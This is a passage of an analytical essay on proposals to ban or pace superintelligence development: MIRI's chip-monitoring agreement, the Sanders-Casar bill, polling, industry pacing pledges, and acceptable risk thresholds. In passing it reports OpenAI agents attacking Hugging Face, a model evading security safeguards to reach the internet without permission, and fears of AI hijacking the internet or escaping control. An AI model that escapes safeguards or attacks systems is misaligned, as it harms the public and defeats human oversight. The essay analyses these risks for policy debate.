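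Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Governments would search for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual format for training, so a hidden cluster of 16 running at half that speed would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one.

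The most controversial part of the agreement is a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run that needs no approval could produce a model as capable as the largest permitted run does today. Without the ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so interviews and whistleblower schemes might be enough to detect it.

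Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. The main text does not specify those means, but a country that believed its survival was at stake might well consider force.

The restrictions would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. The authors suggest requiring a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These requirements expand on the Statement's scientific condition. Public support is not on their list, though world leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Only the United States and China would be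 on the council at first, so people elsewhere would have little say in when the restrictions ended.

The paper that proposed the agreement in November 2025 judged that it would work technically if countries adopted it then, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. It also warned that delay would make the agreement less effective. Controls on training are enough only while no existing model is dangerous to run. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments must also control how people use it, which requires more intrusive inspections. Anthropic told investors a year later that it had met its own threshold for automating AI research, so the agreement probably already needs stricter controls than the paper proposed.

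### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation for a national ban on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, presents the ban as a way to hold companies to their own promises. It quotes earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if safety fell behind, and says none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up those pledges. That is unfair to OpenAI, which had paused its largest training run in August, although it had restarted the run before the announcement.

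*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

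The ban is stricter than the Statement in one respect, because scientific agreement and public support would not lift it unless Congress changed the law. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called in the Senate in 2023 for an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban that applies to only one country. He prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let developers build more powerful general systems once they had shown "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could align and control them. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a reason to research alignment and control. Unlike the Statement, the passage he quotes does not require public support.

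The bill's definitions have caused more trouble. It counts an AI as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that human-level AI. The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the ability to deceive people.

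Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which are on the bill's list. Since the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, it would appear to outlaw today's leading models. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and according to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to modify these models rather than destroy them. A ban on possession could also stop safety researchers from studying the systems they most need to understand.

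Better drafting could fix some of this. MIRI's limit on computing power is much easier to apply, since an inspector can measure computing power without judging what a model can do. The limit is also cruder, because it would stop a large harmless model and could miss a small dangerous one. A law that defines superintelligence by its abilities restricts the right thing but depends on tests that developers already find hard to interpret.

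Some people inside the companies support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. He thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and said, "We shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted something more measured.

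*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders gave a speech supporting it on December 2 and plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, which should make hearings easier to get. But President Trump opposes strict regulation and could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" aimed at AI that builds better AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans.

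### What Americans want

Sanders maintains that the public is on his side, and polls partly support this claim. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI development "until safety is proven", and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. When asked who should decide about superhuman AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies building it in fourth place. These answers fit the Statement's demand for an outside judge quite well.

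The AI Policy Institute got a different result when it offered voters milder measures as an alternative to a ban. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026, in which a majority preferred measures to make the deployment of AI safe to both an outright ban and leaving the industry alone. The two results may not conflict, since someone who wants a pause until AI is proven safe might reasonably dislike the word "ban". Chance alone would shift figures from samples this large by only two or three percentage points, so the choice of questions probably matters more than sampling error. In American polls on a general pause in AI research, support has ranged from 51 to 61 percent, and was lowest when the wording was comparatively neutral.

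Both organisations also have a stake in the debate. The Future of Life Institute was about to launch its Statement when it ran its survey, and the AI Policy Institute exists to inform policymakers about AI oversight. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Sanders also cites November's local votes, in which 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres passed, though many of those voters may have been thinking about their neighbourhood rather than superintelligence.

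None of these surveys shows that the public has given or refused consent the way a patient does. Patients hear about the risks and alternatives before they decide, while people who answer a poll may never have thought about the question. The polls do count against any claim that the public has already agreed to the companies' plans. They are weaker evidence for a permanent ban, and they cover only people in the United States.

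### Whether a prohibition could ever end

Scientists may never reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe, because they would have to agree about a system that nobody is allowed to build. Karnofsky has argued that researchers learn about safety mainly by experimenting on real AI. People would also argue about whose opinion counts, since many experts work for companies that would profit from a launch and others have spent years warning against one. A temporary prohibition could then become permanent without anyone choosing that, and people whom superintelligence might have cured would die.

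Scher and colleagues want a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would not be enough. Leaders could end a long halt early, but extending a short one would mean negotiating again just as companies were preparing to restart. Meanwhile, researchers could study existing models, which are far more capable than anything available when Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about this.

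AI might also do the alignment research itself, which would shorten the wait. The authors think this could work if developers were much more careful than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs able to help might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. Any of these AIs might also be misaligned, so researchers would have to judge whether to trust their results.

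Supporters of the Statement can also argue that if scientists still disagree after decades about whether a system would kill everyone, that is a good reason not to switch it on. This should convince people who accept the argument from consent, but not necessarily those who share Bostrom's priorities, because experts can disagree about a risk that is in fact small enough to take. Even people who accept the argument from consent would find it hard to defend a prohibition that could be lifted only if experts agreed almost unanimously, since a few stubborn or self-interested experts could then decide for everyone.

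### Enforcement, state power and rivals

A government that could find every large group of AI chips and question the researchers who might misuse them could also use those powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of their agreement, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow and under the control of several countries.

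This comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts it is coming would see the surveillance as a definite harm and the tyranny of a few executives as speculation. The precedents are also imperfect, because chips and programming skills have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium. Much would depend on whether inspectors looked only at large data centres, as the authors intend, or had to search more widely as algorithms improved.

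Rivals are another difficulty, and MIRI's reasoning about them counts against a ban in the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement binding only the two countries might gain a couple of years. Marcus also thinks a unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind.

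The argument from consent still gives a company a reason to hold back, since a rival's plan to endanger everyone does not give the company permission to do the same. But a government also has a duty to protect its citizens from the rival, and staying out of the race may not protect them. Whether states would gain from a joint moratorium is a separate question that depends heavily on whether they could detect cheating.

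The bill's sponsors accept that they need other countries to cooperate. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits, including a ban on superintelligence, with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Trump said that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Researchers at MIRI did not expect governments to sign their proposed agreement soon, and have suggested reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust.

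## The view that the leading developers should slow down together

Many people at frontier companies favour pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities across the leading developers so that safety work can keep up. They don't want a prohibition, and they don't expect any company to slow down much by itself.

As an invented example, suppose the developers produce a new generation of models every four months but need nine months to make each one safe. After three generations, 12 months have passed but the safety work needed 27, so it is 15 months behind. Under pacing, every leading developer would take about nine months per generation. A halt would stop all of them from training anything stronger until they had met some further condition. If only one company paused, it could catch up on its own safety work, but its rivals would pull ahead with models that were less and less safe.

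### The employees' request

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have signed. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate until no one can understand or control the results. Competition stops each company and each country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing down together.

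The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political means of controlling how fast automated AI development goes. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who thinks a slowdown may never be necessary could still sign. This may help explain why so many senior people did, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. In 2008, Legg told Yudkowsky that a team that solved safety first would probably lose the race.

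Some signatories added comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Siegler (2026) points out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there was still no formal agreement a month later. But the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test models from the whole industry.

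### Why Amodei changed his mind

On September 12, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must now improve their models more slowly. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or hacking, so studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine of insight into what can go wrong.

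This is a good reason to expect that a pause in 2023 would have produced little alignment research, but governments could have used the pause to start work on the tools that the July signatories say are still missing.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking the computers connected to it.

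He believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk by spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. His claim depends on how quickly the risk would fall, which he does not estimate. At the rates Bostrom considered, two years of work would remove 75 percent of the risk if it halved each year, but only 19 percent if it fell by a tenth each year.

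Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
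- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Evaluators would make it possible to verify a slowdown, but they would not cause one by themselves.

### What the other companies endorsed

The heads of the other three leading developers responded the same day, and Berkowitz quotes their replies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis thought the essay "points towards the right path forward" but said the details needed working through. None of these replies includes a rate, a date or a limit.

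Altman was the most specific about what his company would do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, while saying that pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

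On September 29, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a more formal agreement when their leaders met President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the pledge's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

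That principle is nearly the opposite of pacing. The July signatories wanted tools for coordination because they thought no company could realistically slow down alone, whereas the accord makes each company responsible for itself. The accord's controls and audits may make development more careful, but they do not limit its speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

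Amodei signed the accord and later welcomed it because it encourages the whole industry to take measures similar to embedded evaluators. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline is an arrangement between governments rather than a company's promise, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

### What the companies had done by December

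Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November, and OpenAI had announced agreements with four outside assessors. Both companies had also delayed training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, while Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

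Anthropic is also trying out a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei rightly describes this as a small first step. If a generation takes four months, the wait lengthens it by at most about 12 percent, and the company's older models can continue the research in the meantime.

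On November 30, Amodei also outlined a law that would apply to every frontier company. He wants it to require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence the same day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on the limits. According to Downes, OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which normally measures how well a model predicts text. That would give the companies a common scale, but a model's score would not directly show whether it could hack a power grid or deceive its developers.

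The companies have so far taken real steps to slow down, but each could end its delay or waiting period whenever it chose. It is also unclear how much they have slowed. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. That was before Anthropic announced its delay, and the company might have been moving even faster without the steps it had already taken.

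### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Six months before Amodei's essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a more general case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026). Safety work takes time, and he argues that in some realistic scenarios developers will need more time than a race allows, and that without it everyone will die or lose control of the future. He thinks people who accept this but oppose all serious restraint are in effect saying that, in those scenarios, "our plan is to die".

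The argument supports what Carlsmith calls building the brakes, so that people can slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. This is close to what the July signatories asked for. The argument does not show that developers should slow down now, and it should not persuade someone who thinks such scenarios are fantasy. Carlsmith accepts that even someone who takes them seriously might reject a particular plan for restraint because it would do more harm in other scenarios.

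Carlsmith also thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to cooperate. They often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. He thinks it may be more like a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and each does best by taking part if the others do.

He imagines two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense to rush too, because doing so lowers the risk and puts one's own country in charge if things go well. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points.

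Whether holding back together is worth it depends on how much each side fears a world led by the other. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, survival under its own country's leadership at 1, and survival under shared leadership halfway between 1 and the value it gives survival under the rival's leadership. Holding back together is then better than rushing alone if the government values survival under the rival's leadership at more than about 1/9. A government that sees the rival's leadership as almost as bad as extinction would still rush.

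A government or company that does not believe in the danger would rush too, and might not want an agreement. Expectations also matter in a stag hunt, because a country that assumes its rival will cheat has reason to cheat first. Public statements of support, even without commitments, can therefore make each side more confident that the others would cooperate.

Carlsmith devotes much of the essay to how restraint could go wrong. He worries most that it could concentrate power, particularly if governments merge AI development into a single project or if one country uses military dominance to enforce the rules. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states. A badly designed slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or let progress build up and then arrive faster than society can adapt. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, but he disagrees with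 people who would give up technical safety research to campaign for it.

### Competition law and the companies' motives

Rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, which competition law generally forbids. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

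A company is free to admit evaluators or delay its own training without agreeing anything with its competitors, but an agreement about how fast they will all train is much riskier. A law that sets the same limit for every company would avoid that risk, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this within a single country. Each company would show a government regulator that its next step was safe, much as aircraft makers do, but would otherwise compete as before and would not have to share its secrets with rivals.

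Some critics suspect that the companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. David Sacks, the former Trump official, wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their proposals would prove "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that slowed everyone equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead.

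This does not explain why companies further behind also support pacing. Employees of Meta and Thinking Machines signed the July statement, though their companies would have less to gain from keeping everyone in place. Amodei has also asked for policies that a company seeking lenient rules would normally oppose. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he says complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, strongly agrees with him on both points.

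Even a self-interested proposal could make the world safer, but the companies' interests are a good reason not to let them set the pace themselves. Karpf mainly asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection applies more strongly to the September accord than to Amodei's essay, which calls for government regulation.

### Chinese developers and verification

Berkowitz observes that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt in September. Amodei's answer is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues at MIRI put that lead at about six months in 2025. If it is still about that long, companies in democracies cannot gain the year or two that Amodei wants unless China slows down too or their lead grows.

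Amodei wants both strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China and international agreements on AI, and he ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Getting rivals to agree to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that each side would give up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War treaties that limited missiles but left both sides able to deter an attack. The comparison is reasonable if both sides slow down equally and can check on each other. But the easiest agreements would not slow development at all, and China might see a speed limit combined with export controls as a way to keep it permanently behind.

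Limits on chips would be much easier to verify than limits on algorithms. Carlsmith notes that only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and that large data centres are hard to hide. He also cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach a paused leader's level in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. An agreement might slow this progress, since researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up.

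Carlsmith compares this to the treaty banning biological weapons, which lacked effective verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years despite the treaty. Checking for secret AI research as thoroughly as inspectors can check for data centres might take frightening levels of surveillance. He concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling chips, but perhaps not for decades. A few years would be enough for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

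Unlike a complete halt, pacing requires someone to approve each new step, which is difficult to arrange internationally. A national regulator can study a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, but an international body would probably have staff from rival countries. The United States might expect anything it showed them to reach China, where it could help a secret project. Carlsmith thinks AI-assisted verification or more neutral evaluators might help, but he knows of no complete solution.

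### What the extra time would be for

Amodei warns against wasting a slowdown. He wants companies to use the time to study and align current models, and thinks the public also needs time to decide how society should use AI. Carlsmith likewise puts alignment research first, but expects AI to do much of it because human researchers are scarce and slow. If people had to do all the work, a slowdown of a year or two might bring little progress on the harder versions of the alignment problem.

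Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use a much longer halt to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment later. A slowdown of a year or two would be too short for the methods Carlsmith considers. He expects biological methods to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop them and the enhanced people would then have to do the alignment work. Copying a human brain in a computer could be quicker if AI helped, but he thinks this is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

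A slower pace does not guarantee that companies will spend the extra time on safety. They could improve their products, look for better algorithms to use once the limits loosen, or shift work to other models, as happened at OpenAI when it restricted Astra. Carlsmith therefore prefers restraints that continue to apply at each new level of capability over a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Under such restraints, a company would have to show progress on safety before it could move on.

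Companies would also have to decide which research counts as safety work. Like capabilities research, automated alignment research needs capable models and a lot of computing power, and the same discovery can advance both. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research aimed at improving capabilities, so its effect depends partly on how the company classifies its own projects.

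## How likely success must be

Slowing down gives developers more time, but someone still has to decide when the odds of success are good enough to proceed. Simple arithmetic shows how much the required odds depend on what would happen if developers did not proceed.

### Building now, later or never

If a successful superintelligence has a value of 1 and a catastrophe has a value of 0, a future in which nobody ever builds superintelligence has some value *s* in between, which accounts for the other dangers people would face. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected value of building is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. So building is better than never building only if *p* is greater than *s*.

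People who disagree about *s* will therefore require very different odds of success. Bostrom's comparison of 40 remaining years of life with 1,400 implies an *s* of about 0.03, so a chance of about 3 percent would be enough. Someone who thinks humanity could prosper for ages without superintelligence might put *s* at 0.95 and want at least a 95 percent chance. "More likely than not" is the right standard only if *s* is 0.5. If *s* is 0.95, a launch with a 51 percent chance of success exchanges a future worth 0.95 for a gamble worth 0.51.

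The required chance of success is higher if some outcomes are worse than extinction. Suppose success has a value of 1 and a catastrophe would be equally bad, with a value of −1. Building is then better than never building only if *p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than *s*, where *p* is the chance of success and *s* is the value of never building. If *s* is 0.5, the chance of success must exceed 75 percent.

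Developers can also build later. Let *p* be the chance of success now, *q* the chance after a delay, and *c* the fraction of the value lost by waiting. Building now is worth *p* and building later is worth *q*(1 − *c*), so waiting is better if *c* is less than 1 − *p*/*q*. With an 80 percent chance now and a 90 percent chance later, waiting is better if it loses less than about 11 percent of the value.

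The table shows the longest delay worth accepting under two views of how much each year of delay loses. The first uses the 2.5 percent annual death rate from Bostrom's model of people now alive. The second assumes the future contains a billion equally valuable years, so each year of delay loses a billionth of its value.

| Chance now | Chance later | Most that waiting may cost | Longest wait at 2.5% a year | Longest wait at a billionth a year |
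|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 44% | 23 years | 440 million years |
| 80% | 90% | 11% | 4.7 years | 110 million years |
| 90% | 99% | 9% | 3.8 years | 91 million years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9% | 4 months | 9 million years |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09% | 13 days | 900,000 years |

Someone who counts only people now alive would launch at 99 percent rather than spend six months raising the odds to 99.9 percent.

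In the formula, *c* is a loss of value, which may be much smaller than the loss of money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a model in which avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year. Under the formula, raising the chance of success from 90 to 100 percent justifies losing only 10 percent of the value. The two results are compatible, because people made extremely rich by AI could lose most of their income and still live well.

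Building now makes sense only if *p* is greater than both *s* and *q*(1 − *c*). In the example where *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, building now is worse than never building if *s* is 0.85. Waiting and then building is then better than never building only if the delay reduces the value of success by less than about 6 percent. If a rival will build regardless, the comparison changes, because holding back may neither prevent advanced AI nor delay it.

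### Limits that people have proposed

Most AI companies have not set a limit on the probability of catastrophe. They use capability thresholds as a stand-in, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A framework may specify the harm but not the probability. The one from Elon Musk's xAI, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers requests that pose a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* calls direct limits on risk more principled than capability thresholds, but harder to use.

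The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government might require each company to keep the existential risk it poses below 1 percent per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that risk. If three companies each stayed at the limit for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30 percent.

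The AI Futures Project itself calls its 1 percent limit "enormously high". It started from an example in which AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation could cut that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The 1 percent figure is therefore a guess at what one country could achieve. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes a risk threshold, above which someone must act, from risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will withstand. The AI Futures Project proposes a threshold but doesn't claim that the public would tolerate the risk below it.

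A much stricter proposal would forbid any system with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If the only alternative were never to build, the limit would imply that *s* is at least 0.999999, so superintelligence would add almost nothing to human life. The limit is easier to defend if waiting does little harm, or if people have a right not to be endangered without their consent.

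Critics often compare AI with aviation. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, the probability of a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner should be on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. But this limit applies separately to each way the aircraft's systems could fail. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that regulators wanted less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours, and divided this among an assumed 100 failure conditions. A whole AI system should therefore be compared with the limit of one in 10 million per hour, which is still far stricter than 1 percent a month.

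According to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death in the British nuclear industry is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the US nuclear regulator's advisers proposed a goal in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, of at most one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Three AI companies using up the 1 percent allowance would have a yearly chance of catastrophe about 3,000 times higher, and the harm would be far worse.

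The advisers also compared nuclear power with coal, its main alternative. They estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, they proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. They also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Both the comparison with alternatives and the extra weight for large accidents are relevant to superintelligence, but regulators have never applied them to an accident that could kill everyone.

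### Arthur Compton and the atmosphere

Physicists working on the atomic bomb considered such an accident. At Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer raised the concern with Arthur Compton, one of the directors of the bomb project.

The evidence for Compton's reported limit is one magazine interview, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 17 years after the discussion. Later writers disagree about the number. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would go ahead only if calculations gave less than a three-in-a-million chance of disaster. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, which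 is a ninth of the other figure. The first version is more plausible, because "slightly less" makes more sense as a comparison with a limit fixed beforehand.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, told Horgan in 1991 that the idea that it might ignite the atmosphere was "absolute nonsense". He had quickly worked out that the reaction was incredibly unlikely, and he said that Emil Konopinski and another physicist later showed it to be impossible. According to Bethe, Compton had seen neither calculation. When another physicist revived Compton's story in 1975, Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of that happening.

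Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan reproduces, suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down how seriously people had taken it in 1945. In a 1946 paper, Konopinski, Teller and a colleague found that a fusion reaction in air would always lose more energy than it could pass on. In the worst case, the energy lost would be only about 1.6 times the energy passed on, which they found a little uncomfortable given how much they did not know. But that case required a temperature of tens of billions of degrees, far beyond any weapon they had in mind. Teller asked for a new calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and the result was essentially the same.

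The physicists therefore agreed that the bomb was safe, and disagreed mainly about how much checking was needed. The calculations Wellerstein describes gave a margin of safety rather than a probability like three in a million. The remaining danger was that the physics contained a mistake.

Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He was comparing that risk with Nazi rule, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the first test in July 1945, so the case for taking any given risk was weaker than it had been in 1942.

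The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to follow Compton's example. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that he and three students propose calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*, he calculated a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. But physicists in the 1940s had a good theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

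### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A limit on risk is of little use if nobody can meet it in time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) asks when a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline. The deadline requires every milestone in AI capability to arrive no more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

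In the model, a company divides its growing computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The danger in any month is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*)

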